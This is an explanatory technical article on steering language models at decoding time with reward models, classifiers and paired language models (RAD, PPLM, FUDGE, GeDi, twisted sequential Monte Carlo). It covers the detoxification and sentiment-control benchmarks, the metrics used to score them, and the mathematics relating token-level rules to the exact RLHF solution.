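# Steering Language Models with Token-Level Reward Models: Detoxification and Sentiment Control

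## Steering a language model without retraining it

Guided decoding controls the text a language model produces without changing the model's weights. A second model, usually much smaller, scores the words that could come next, and those scores raise or lower each word's chance of appearing. The large model is called the base model and the small one the guide. Researchers have used the method mainly to keep abuse out of generated text (detoxification) and to give the text a positive or negative tone (sentiment control). Most published measurements come from OpenAI's GPT-2 models of 2019 and Meta's LLaMA models of 2023. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a guide that predicts a reward, a number for how well a text fits the desired property. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) introduces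 a way to predict such rewards with less computation.

### From prefix to next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them for GPT-2). It produces text one token at a time. At each step it takes in the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything generated so far, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A higher logit means a likelier token, but logits can be negative and have no fixed sum, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

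$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the prefix, $V$ the vocabulary and $z_v$ the logit of token $v$. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, but adding 1 to just one multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by about 2.7. Guided decoding uses such additions to steer the model. The decoding program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prefix and starts the next step.

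The program draws tokens at random because searching for the most probable text yields output that is bland, incoherent or repetitive, as *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) showed. Drawing from all 50,000 tokens also causes problems. The thousands of least likely tokens have unreliable probabilities, and together they carry enough weight that a bad one eventually gets drawn. The usual solution is to remove these tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest probabilities. Nucleus sampling, which the same paper proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen value p. Both methods set the probabilities of the discarded tokens to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. In the toy example, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the two most likely tokens (0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91) and rescales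 their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27.

Unlike top-k sampling, nucleus sampling tends to keep fewer tokens when the model is more certain. After "The capital of France is", a nucleus may shrink to a single token, while top-k sampling with k = 20 still admits twenty. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) describes this difference in terms of entropy, the spread of the distribution, which top-k sampling ignores. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical justification for discarding low-probability tokens. It proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language.

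Truncation also limits what a guide can do. If the program discards the least likely tokens under the base model before applying the guide, the guide can only rerank the tokens that remain.

### What goes wrong without steering

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran this text through an automatic toxicity scorer, which rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic even though OpenAI had already filtered out a list of offensive Reddit communities. They then took sentence openings that the scorer rated non-toxic, even if the rest of the sentence was toxic, and had five language models continue each opening 25 times. Depending on the model, between 44% and 60% of these openings led to at least one toxic continuation. The rate was 50% for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and 48% for the smallest GPT-2.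 Deng and Raffel later found that size also made little difference among unguided LLaMA models, whose rates were between 20% and 22% from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. They used a newer version of the scorer, so these rates are not comparable with the 2020 figures.

A harmless opening can lead to abuse because many stock phrases have a rude ending. A sentence that breaks off at "full of" may continue with "surprises" or with an insult, and Gehman and colleagues found such openings among the prompts that led every model they tested to produce highly toxic text. They banned a list of slurs and swearwords by setting the probability of each word to zero, but the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 43%, because a sentence can be abusive without using any word on the list. The acceptable rate depends on the use, but *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large language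 model from Google, calls even one toxic suggestion in a hundred very problematic for applications.

Tone drifts in a similar way. In *DExperts*, a paper on steering with pairs of small language models, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 continue 100,000 sentence openings from the web. More of the openings led to mostly negative continuations than to mostly positive ones. Unguided GPT-2 continued "Trust in automation can only evolve from" with "within the market itself. No higher education, no corporate jobs". Steered towards the positive, it wrote "awareness and acceptance of the importance of automation to business success", and steered towards the negative, "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent". Sentiment control aims to produce such a shift on demand while the text still follows from its opening.

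### The toxicity test

The standard test uses prompts from a collection that Gehman and colleagues built. They scored sentences from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, and sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because a plain random sample would contain few toxic sentences. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, and about 77,000 of these prompts were non-toxic. Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts at random and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Deng and Raffel adopted the same protocol, as did Troshin and colleagues. Using only non-toxic prompts tests the case that worries developers most, in which a user has done nothing to invite abuse.

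The scorer is Perspective API, a free online service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives any short text a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic when it is rude or unreasonable enough that it would probably make others leave the conversation. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call the service the de facto standard for measuring toxicity, but warn that its score doesn't correspond to how severe a text is or how many people would object to it. The service will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

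Two metrics summarise the 250,000 scores. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. It measures how toxic the worst continuation tends to be. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

Both measures are based on the worst of 25 continuations, so they are much higher than the toxicity of a typical continuation. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, a toxic rate of 48% would need only 2.6% of continuations to be toxic. This is only a rough guide, because prompts differ widely in risk. Scores also depend on the year the text was scored, because Jigsaw kept updating the service. In 2021, Liu and colleagues reported an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 and a toxic rate of 0.520 for unguided GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel, who queried the service in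 May and June 2023, got 0.384 and 0.257.

### The sentiment test

For sentiment Liu and colleagues built their own prompts. They split OpenWebText sentences in half, kept openings of 4 to 10 tokens and sampled 100,000 of them. GPT-2 Large then produced 25 continuations of each, and a classifier labelled every continuation positive or negative. The counts decided which prompts entered the test:

| Prompt set | Number of prompts | Positive continuations out of 25, unguided GPT-2 Large | Direction of steering |
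|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2,500 | 0 | towards positive |
| Neutral | 5,000 | 12 or 13 | towards positive and, in a separate run, towards negative |
| Positive | 2,500 | 24 or 25 | towards negative |

A "negative prompt" is therefore one that GPT-2 Large continued negatively every time, whatever its wording. Some of these prompts may look ordinary to a reader, and another base model might not continue them negatively.

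The measure is the positive rate, the share of continuations that the classifier labels positive. By construction it is 0% for the unguided model on negative prompts, 50% on neutral ones and 99% on positive ones. When the aim is a negative tone, a lower positive rate is better. The classifier is a DistilBERT model, a small network for reading text, which according to Deng and Raffel learned from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels. (Liu and colleagues name SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment.)

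### Fluency, diversity and closeness to the unguided text

A guide could get perfect scores on toxicity or sentiment by making the base model repeat "wonderful" twenty times, so both tests also check the quality of the text.

Perplexity measures how surprising another language model finds the continuation. For a continuation of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

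where $P$ comes from the judging model and $x_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and all tokens before $x_t$. If the judging model gave every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. Researchers read a lower value as more fluent. The judge is GPT-2 XL for text from GPT-2, while Troshin and colleagues use OLMo, an open model from another family, for text from LLaMA-2. A perplexity means little without the name of its judge, because a different judge assigns different probabilities to the same text.

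Very repetitive text can also have low perplexity, so the tests include a measure of diversity. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and Dist-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the length of the text. "The cat saw the cat" has five words and three different two-word runs, so its Dist-2 is 0.6. Unguided GPT-2 Large scores 0.85 on both Dist-2 and Dist-3 in Deng and Raffel's toxicity experiment.

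Troshin and colleagues also report MAUVE, a measure that Pillutla and colleagues introduced in *MAUVE* (2021) to gauge how far machine text is from human text. Troshin and colleagues use the unguided model's output instead of human text, so the score measures how much the guide has changed the base model's output. They turn each continuation into a vector with a network called ELECTRA, group the vectors into clusters, and compare how the guided and unguided texts are distributed across the clusters. A score near 1 means the distributions are almost the same. On negative prompts, a successful guide has to move the text away from what the base model would have produced, so success there lowers MAUVE somewhat.

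Pushing the text harder towards the target usually makes it less fluent, so one pair of numbers is not enough to tell which guide is better. Troshin and colleagues therefore vary the strength of the push and compare whole curves, which show how fluent the text remains at each level of toxicity.

### Changing the weights, changing the decoding, or discarding bad text

Remedies fall into two groups, fine-tuning and decoding-time methods. Fine-tuning changes the base model's weights by training it further, either on text with the wanted property or to increase a reward. Generating text then takes no more computation than before. Deng and Raffel list the drawbacks: performance can drop on text unlike the new training data, the work must be repeated for each model, and training a very large model is expensive. Decoding-time methods keep the weights and change how the next token is chosen. They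 need only the base model's logits, or the top few of them, which a company may expose through an online interface even when it keeps the weights private. The same guide can be used with many base models. However, these methods need extra computation at every token, and before 2023 they often controlled the text less well than fine-tuning did.

There is also a simpler idea: generate freely, run a classifier over the results and throw away whatever fails. If a share s of continuations passes, this takes 1/s attempts on average. For toxicity that can be a fair bargain, since most continuations of a harmless prompt pass the first time. It is a poor one for the negative prompts of the sentiment test, where GPT-2 Large failed 25 times out of 25. (Liu and colleagues picked the prompts for that result, so a fresh batch would contain the odd success.)

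Their timings allow a rough comparison. An unguided continuation took 0.094 seconds, and one with their largest guides took 0.334 seconds. With those guides, 36% of continuations of negative prompts came out positive, so each success took about 0.92 seconds, as long as ten unguided attempts. On these figures, generating unguided continuations and discarding the failures is slower than guidance when fewer than about one in ten passes, even without counting the classifier's time. A larger base model favours guidance more, because each failed attempt takes more computation while the guide stays small. Deng and Raffel estimate that their guide adds only about 3% to the computation of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Longer texts also favour guidance, because every part of the text has to pass. If half of all 20-token stretches pass, independently of one another, only one 100-token text in 32 passes.

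One advantage of discarding is that its classifier scores complete texts. A guide has to score texts that have barely begun, which ordinary classifiers aren't trained to do.

A reward model over prefixes is trained to predict, from an unfinished text, how strongly the finished text will have a desired property. Its input is the prompt, the tokens generated so far and one candidate for the next token, and its output is a single number. During generation, the program computes this number for each candidate, multiplies it by a chosen steering strength and adds the result to the candidate's logit, so that tokens likely to lead to the desired kind of text are chosen more often.

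## How a reward changes the choice of the next token

In reward-augmented decoding (RAD), Deng and Raffel draw the next token from this distribution:

$$P_\beta(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v + \beta r_v}}{\sum_{u \in C} e^{z_u + \beta r_u}}, \qquad v \in C$$

Here $C$ contains the k tokens with the highest logits, $r_v$ is the reward (between 0 and 1) that the reward model predicts for the prefix with $v$ appended, and $\beta$ is the steering strength. With $\beta = 0$, the formula reduces to ordinary top-k sampling.

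### One turn of the decoding loop

The program starts with the prompt as its prefix and repeats six steps:

1. Run the base model on the prefix and find the k tokens with the highest logits.
2. Keep those k logits and drop all the others.
3. Append each of the k tokens to the prefix in turn, which gives k texts that differ only in their last token, and run the reward model on each.
4. Multiply each reward by β, add it to the token's logit and apply the softmax function to the k sums.
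5. Draw one token at random from the resulting probabilities.
6. Append that token to the prefix. Stop if it is the end-of-text token, and otherwise return to step 1.

The rewards affect the base model's later output only through the chosen token, which becomes part of the next prefix. Most of the extra computation is in step 3, because with k = 20, a continuation of 20 tokens needs 400 reward predictions.

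### Only differences in reward matter

Because $e^{z_v + \beta r_v} = e^{z_v} \cdot e^{\beta r_v}$, the rule multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\beta r_v}$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. The table shows this calculation for three candidates.

| Token | Base probability | Reward | Probability at β = 10 | Probability at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.15 | about 0 |
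| B | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

Token A starts out twice as likely as B. B's reward is higher by 0.2, so at β = 10 its odds relative to A grow by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4, and B becomes 3.7 times as likely as A. C has the highest reward, 0.05 above B's, but B started out three times as likely as C. At β = 10 the difference in reward multiplies C's odds relative to B by only 1.6, so C remains less likely than B. At β = 100 it multiplies them by 148, and C is chosen almost every time.

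As with logits, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the token probabilities. A guide can therefore predict an unwanted property, such as toxicity. If $t_v$ is the toxicity predicted for token $v$, subtracting $\beta t_v$ from each token's logit has the same effect as adding $\beta(1 - t_v)$.

A drawback of the rule is that it does not detect when all k candidates are bad. When they all have a reward of 0.1, the program draws from the same probabilities as when they all have a reward of 0.9. If every likely next word would make the text abusive, the program still has to pick one of them. It can avoid reaching such a point only if the reward model already predicted lower rewards for the tokens that led there.

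### Reward against distance from the base model

Other formulas would favour high-reward tokens too. The program could, for instance, multiply each probability by the reward itself. The case for the exponential is that it solves a simple trade-off exactly. Let $p$ be the base model's probabilities for the candidates and $q$ any other set of probabilities for them. A good $q$ has a high expected reward but stays close to $p$, so that the text remains fluent. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

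$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{v} q_v \log \frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If $q$ always picks a token to which $p$ gives a probability of 0.1, the divergence is log 10, about 2.3 (logarithms here are natural). The trade-off is then to choose $q$ so as to maximise

$$\sum_v q_v r_v - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

To solve it, define $q^*_v = p_v e^{\beta r_v} / Z$, where $Z = \sum_u p_u e^{\beta r_u}$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this definition gives $r_v = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \frac{q^*_v}{p_v} + \log Z\right)$. Substituting that for $r_v$ turns the quantity to be maximised into

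$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The second is a penalty that is zero only when $q = q^*$, so the best choice is $q^*$, which is RAD's rule.

The three candidates above provide a check. At β = 10, keeping the base probabilities gives an expected reward of 0.785 with no divergence penalty. Always choosing C gives 0.95, but a penalty of 0.23 reduces this to 0.72. RAD's probabilities give 0.885 with a penalty of 0.046, which leaves 0.84, the highest possible value. The steering strength β sets the size of the penalty, so one unit of divergence subtracts 0.1 from the reward at β = 10 and 0.01 at β = 100.

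### From one token to a whole text

This argument covers one token at a time, but the purpose of steering is a good finished text. The same trade-off applies to whole texts if $q$ and $p$ become distributions over complete continuations $y$ and $r(y)$ becomes the reward of the complete text. That is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of fine-tuning, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. The algebra carries over and gives the ideal distribution:

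$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Now $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible continuation. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{94}$ continuations of 20 tokens, so no program can compute the sum.

To generate such a text token by token, the program needs the ideal probability of each next token. This is the total ideal probability of all the complete texts that contain the token at that point. Adding them up gives

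$$\pi^*(v \mid x) \;\propto\; p(v \mid x) \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta r(y)} \mid x, v\right]$$

where the expectation is over the ways in which the unguided base model might finish the text after $v$. In terms of logits, the exact rule adds $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r(y)}]$ to $z_v$. RAD adds β times the reward model's prediction. Since Deng and Raffel train that model with a squared error, which is smallest when the prediction equals the average final reward, RAD's term is roughly $\beta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)]$, with the average taken over texts like those in the training data.

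Whether rewards are averaged before or after exponentiating can change which token the program picks more often. Suppose a risky token leads to a final reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, a safe token always leads to 0.6, and the base model finds both tokens equally likely. At β = 10, RAD's rule, which averages first, adds 5 to the logit of the risky token and 6 to that of the safe one, so the program picks the safe token 73% of the time. The exact rule, which exponentiates first, adds $\log(\tfrac12 e^{10} + \tfrac12)$, about 9.3, to the risky token and 6 to the safe one, so the program picks the risky token more than 96% of the time.

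The exact rule favours the gamble because steering continues after this token. If the next word is a fifty-fifty choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, the steered program will choose the bad branch only about once in 22,000 draws. Forcing the choice to go one way adds a divergence of log 2, which subtracts 0.07 from the reward at β = 10, so the risky token is worth 0.93. An opening such as "full of" carries this kind of risk because either "surprises" or an insult can follow. The exact rule would usually keep the phrase and avoid the insult at the next step, whereas RAD's rule tends to avoid the phrase.

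The two rules agree when each candidate's final reward is certain, as it is at the last token. They also nearly agree when β is small, because the exact term then exceeds the simple one by about $\tfrac12\beta^2$ times the variance of the final reward. At β = 0.5, both prefer the safe token in the example, but Deng and Raffel use values from 10 to 500. How much the difference between the rules matters in practice depends on how widely the possible endings vary in reward, and on whether the guide's scores distinguish the good branch from the bad one when generation reaches that point. If they don't, the safe token was the better choice.

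Rashid and colleagues also show that the one-step rule differs from the exact rule. They prove that steering by rewards for unfinished texts gives each token a probability proportional to the ratio of two RLHF solutions, one for texts of length $i$ and one for texts of length $i-1$. These solutions come from separate optimisations, so the result is not the solution for whole texts. As an extreme case, they describe a reward that is correct for every finished text but zero for every unfinished one. With this reward, the one-step rule would leave every token except the last unguided, while the exact rule would let the reward influence the first token.

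They don't regard the gap as fatal, though. They argue that no single text length gives the right solution, and they keep the one-step rule with a reward model trained on unfinished texts. On three text-generation datasets and two base models, this method did better than two earlier guided-decoding methods and about as well as fine-tuning.

### Estimating the exact term

The exact term obeys a rule that links each step to the next, known in reinforcement learning as a soft Bellman equation. Write $Q(x, v)$ for the exact term divided by β. For the last token of a text, $Q$ is simply the reward. For any earlier token,

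$$Q(x, v) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_u p(u \mid x, v)\, e^{\beta Q(xv,\, u)}$$

where $xv$ is the prefix with $v$ appended. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses these equations for a reward that arrives only with the end-of-text token, which matches the toxicity and sentiment tasks. A value for finished texts thus passes backwards to every prefix. Computing it exactly would again mean visiting every continuation, so a network has to learn an approximation.

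*PITA* (2025) points out that the exact term depends only on the rewards of continuations sampled from the unguided base model, so estimating it doesn't require a steered model. But the estimate can be very noisy. Suppose one continuation in a thousand earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. At β = 10 the exact term is about 3.1, almost all of it due to that single continuation. A sample of 100 continuations misses it nine times out of ten, and the estimate is then 0. The average reward, which RAD uses instead, is 0.001, so an estimate of 0 is off by only 0.001. RAD's approximation is somewhat less accurate than the exact term but much easier to learn.

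Other recent methods also build on the exact solution. *MAVIS* (2025) finds the value function iteratively and trains one value model for each goal, so a user can weight the goals against one another during generation. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) starts from the same solution for single tokens and uses a learned value function to re-rank the candidates.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

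Sequential Monte Carlo is a statistical method that works on many drafts at once, dropping weak ones and copying promising ones as it goes. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) apply it to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They assume a function $\phi(y)$ that scores only finished texts and aim to sample texts with probability proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,\phi(y)$. Setting $\phi(y) = e^{\beta r(y)}$ gives the ideal distribution above.

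A learned "twist" function ψ looks ahead for each unfinished draft. Ideally, ψ of a prefix equals the expected value of φ over the base model's ways of finishing it, so its logarithm is the exact term that RAD's rule only approximates. The program keeps K drafts. At each step it extends every draft by one token and gives the draft a weight:

$$w = \frac{p(v \mid x)}{q(v \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\psi(xv)}{\psi(x)}$$

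Here $q$ is the distribution from which the program drew the token. If it drew from the base model, the first fraction is 1 and the weight is the factor by which the draft's ψ changed. A draft whose ψ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a weight of 2, and one whose ψ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 gets 0.5. The program then draws K drafts with replacement in proportion to their weights, so it will probably copy the first and may drop the second. At the last token it replaces ψ with the true φ of the finished text, then picks one text with probability proportional to its final weight.

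That last replacement corrects for errors in the twists, so the finished texts approach the ideal distribution as K grows, whatever ψ the program used. With a poor ψ, the program copies the wrong drafts and needs more drafts to make up for it. RAD works on a single draft and has no such correction, so errors in its reward model directly affect the text.

The program can also draw each token from $q(v \mid x) \propto p(v \mid x)\,\psi(xv)$, which Zhao and colleagues show to be the best choice for a single step. This has the same form as RAD's rule, with log ψ in place of $\beta r_v$. For every token but the last, the weight then becomes $\sum_v p(v \mid x)\,\psi(xv) / \psi(x)$, which doesn't depend on the token drawn. The numerator is the sum that the softmax function divides by. RAD discards this sum after each step, so it has no warning when all continuations of a draft turn out worse than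 expected. With this method, the draft's weight drops and the program can abandon it in favour of another.

Zhao and colleagues learn ψ with a method they call contrastive twist learning, which compares two sets of prefixes. One set comes from approximate samples of the ideal distribution, and the other comes from the distribution that the current ψ produces. Training raises ψ on the first set and lowers it on the second until the two distributions match.

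One experiment tested the method by producing toxic text on purpose, which is useful for finding rare failures of a model. The base model was TinyStories, a network with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and the target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Sampling freely and discarding the stories that missed this target could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Sampling drafts from the base model and using learned twists to decide which to copy and which to drop eventually came very close to the ideal distribution. Using the twists to choose each token came as close with orders of magnitude fewer drafts, and copying and dropping drafts then made no apparent difference.

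That last result makes sense because if ψ were exact, all drafts would have equal weights at every step and resampling would have nothing to correct. In this experiment, then, most of the improvement came from a good look-ahead function. This favours single-draft steering, which takes much less compute, since K drafts need K runs of the base model at every step.

In further tests, Zhao and colleagues measured how far single drafts were from the ideal distribution, again by KL divergence:

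| How the program learned to steer | Toxic stories (TinyStories) | One-star reviews (GPT-2 Medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| A classifier for unfinished texts (FUDGE, 2021) | 3.24 | 1.01 |
| Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.98 | 1.04 |

These figures are weak evidence about RAD's approximation, because the experiments didn't include RAD and in both tasks φ was a classifier's probability instead of an exponential of a reward. With such a φ, training a classifier on unfinished texts targets the correct twist, so the classifier's larger divergence reflects how well it learned. Zhao and colleagues do object in principle to controlled decoding, showing that it doesn't sample from their target distribution. Like RAD, this 2023 method can feed predicted rewards into a softmax function.

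Later work obtains the look-ahead information in different ways. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) keeps the twists and the parallel drafts and adds self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) lists running the scorer for finished texts on the unfinished drafts as an alternative to learned twists. This avoids training a second function, but the scorer's results on half a sentence may mean little.

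*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no look-ahead. It adds random noise to the vector from which the base model computes its logits, generates complete responses and weights each by the exponential of its reward. It then shifts the noise towards the values that produced the responses with the largest weights and repeats the process. For the same number of generated responses, this reached higher rewards than generating freely and keeping the best one. The drawback is that the method generates many complete responses to produce one.

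### Tokens outside the top k

RAD can only rerank the k candidates, since multiplying a discarded token's zero probability by $e^{\beta r_v}$ still gives zero. With k = 2 in the three-token example, RAD discards C before applying any rewards, even though C has the highest one. It then picks B 79% of the time at β = 10 and almost always at β = 100. As β grows, RAD gets closer to always picking the candidate with the highest reward among the k.

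With GPT-2's vocabulary, k = 20 allows 0.04% of the tokens. That is often enough for avoiding abuse, because most harmless openings have harmless likely continuations, but turning a negative text positive may need a word that the base model ranks fiftieth. The cut also gives the program less reason to take risks early, because it can't rescue the phrase "full of" if "surprises" is not among the candidates for the next word.

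Raising k requires more reward predictions and can also make the text less fluent. Deng and Raffel found that a larger k reduced toxicity slightly but hurt fluency by admitting less likely words. Strong steering makes this worse. At β = 100, an error of 0.05 in a predicted reward outweighs a 148-fold difference in base probability, so the sampler could pick one badly overrated token from among thousands. Keeping only the k tokens with the highest logits protects against such errors because it excludes tokens that are implausible under the base model, however high their predicted reward. Choosing candidates by reward as well as by logit would require RAD's reward model to score every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in all, at each step.

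## Classifiers and paired language models as guides

Several guides preceded RAD's reward model, and most of them rest on Bayes' rule. For a text $y$ and an attribute $a$, such as being non-toxic, the rule states

$$P(y \mid a) \propto P(y)\, P(a \mid y)$$

The base model supplies $P(y)$, and a separate classifier supplies $P(a \mid y)$, the probability that the text has the attribute. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to $P(y \mid a)$, so combining them can steer generation toward texts with the attribute without changing the language model. Generating freely and keeping each text with probability $P(a \mid y)$ would sample from this same distribution, but steering aims for it with fewer wasted attempts.

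The rule also works one token at a time:

$$P(v \mid x, a) \propto P(v \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, v)$$

Here $P(a \mid x, v)$ is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if the unguided base model continues after $v$. The program adds $\log P(a \mid x, v)$ to the logit $z_v$. Unlike RAD's rule, this one would make the finished texts follow $P(y \mid a)$ exactly if the predictor were perfect.

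Bayes' rule compares tokens by the ratio of their scores, while RAD uses the difference. Suppose one token leads to non-toxic text 98% of the time and another 49% of the time. Bayes' rule doubles the first token's odds against the second, while RAD, using the same numbers as rewards and β = 10, multiplies them by 134. If the figures were 2% and 1%, Bayes' rule would still double the odds, but RAD would raise them by only 11%. Doubling is a mild correction when the second token leads to toxic text about half the time, so some guides raise the classifier's probability to a power.

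### PPLM: following a classifier's gradient

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, start from Bayes' rule but never score individual tokens. Their method, PPLM, changes the base model's internal state instead. For every earlier token, each layer of a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2) stores two vectors, a key and a value, and the model computes its next logits from these and the latest token. PPLM shifts the stored vectors before each draw:

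1. Run the base model and feed its hidden vectors to a small classifier, which computes $\log P(a \mid x)$.
2. Compute the gradient of that number with respect to the stored vectors, which gives the direction of change that raises it fastest. This takes a backward pass through the base model.
3. Move the stored vectors a short way in that direction. Repeat these steps 3 to 10 times.
4. Run the base model with the shifted vectors and draw the next token from the new probabilities.

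The classifier is a single layer with about 1,000 parameters per attribute. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on film reviews for sentiment and on labelled comments for toxicity. Controlling the topic requires no training, because a list of words can replace the classifier. The program raises the total probability of the listed words.

Following the gradient alone soon produces nonsense that the classifier scores highly. PPLM therefore adds a term to the gradient that penalizes KL divergence from the unmodified model. It also draws each token from a weighted geometric mean of the modified and unmodified probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the modified ones. A scorer that was not used for steering can show whether a method has only exploited its own classifier. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025), which steers with a fine-tuned classifier, reports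 toxicity scores from both that classifier and Perspective API.

In a sentiment experiment, human raters found the wanted tone in 19% of unguided texts and 40% of texts guided by PPLM's gradient. Generating several unguided texts and keeping the one with the highest classifier score did about as well, at 42%. Combining the two methods reached 74%. The gradient alone also lowered the fluency rating from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5, so on this task it was useful mainly for producing better texts to select from.

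Detoxification worked better on some prompts than on others. The share of toxic texts fell from 64% to 5% when the prompts were strings that an attacker had optimised to provoke racist output. When the prompt was only the name of an ethnic group, the share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

PPLM needs the base model's weights, so it cannot be used with models available only through an API. Its repeated passes through the model make it many times slower than the other guides, and it looks only one token ahead. Liu and colleagues found that it occasionally produced text with extremely high perplexity, a sign that the shifted vectors had left the range in which the base model works properly.

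### FUDGE: predicting the finished text from a prefix

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) apply the token-level rule directly. They train a classifier to estimate $P(a \mid x, v)$ on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the full text. A formal sentence of twelve tokens yields twelve examples labelled "formal", even if the first few tokens could also begin an informal one. The classifier thus learns how often such a beginning leads to a formal text.

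At each step, the program takes the 200 most likely tokens under the base model, appends each to the prefix and runs the classifier on each result. It adds the logarithm of the classifier's probability to the corresponding token's logit, then samples the next token from the softmax.

One of Yang and Klein's tasks was to complete rhyming couplets, which requires planning. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. In one case it had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have made sense but come too early. The program generated "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. A guide that checks only whether the text rhymes so far would not favour "pretty".

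The couplet task used three classifiers, for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and the program added their log-probabilities. Adding them is correct if the three properties are independent given the prefix. With these guides, 44% of completions met all the requirements, against 21% after fine-tuning and none with PPLM. PPLM's classifier uses only the last hidden layer, and Yang and Klein suspect that this layer doesn't contain sounds and stresses in an easily usable form.

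The classifiers for couplets were trained on 10 million texts generated by the base model. This data suits the rule because $P(a \mid x, v)$ refers to the base model's own continuations. The classifier for formality in translation was instead trained on human-written sentences about entertainment and music, and the test used transcribed telephone conversations. The average formality score rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, and the guide often just corrected punctuation or capitalization.

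FUDGE can't guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute, since its classifier makes errors and it considers only 200 candidate tokens at each step. The classifier must also divide text into the same tokens as the base model. Yang and Klein note that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant would strengthen the steering, but they don't do this because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule. They didn't test toxicity or sentiment.

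### GeDi: one language model under two labels

A language model can act as a classifier for all next tokens at once, as Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, show. Their guide is a class-conditional language model, which learns from texts that each begin with a label such as "positive" or "negative". During generation, the program runs it twice on the same prefix, once under the wanted label $a$ and once under the unwanted label $\bar{a}$. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into

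$$P(a \mid x, v) = \frac{P(xv \mid a)}{P(xv \mid a) + P(xv \mid \bar{a})}$$

The program already has the probability of $x$ under each label from earlier steps, so it only needs to multiply this by the probability of the new token $v$ to get the probability of $xv$.

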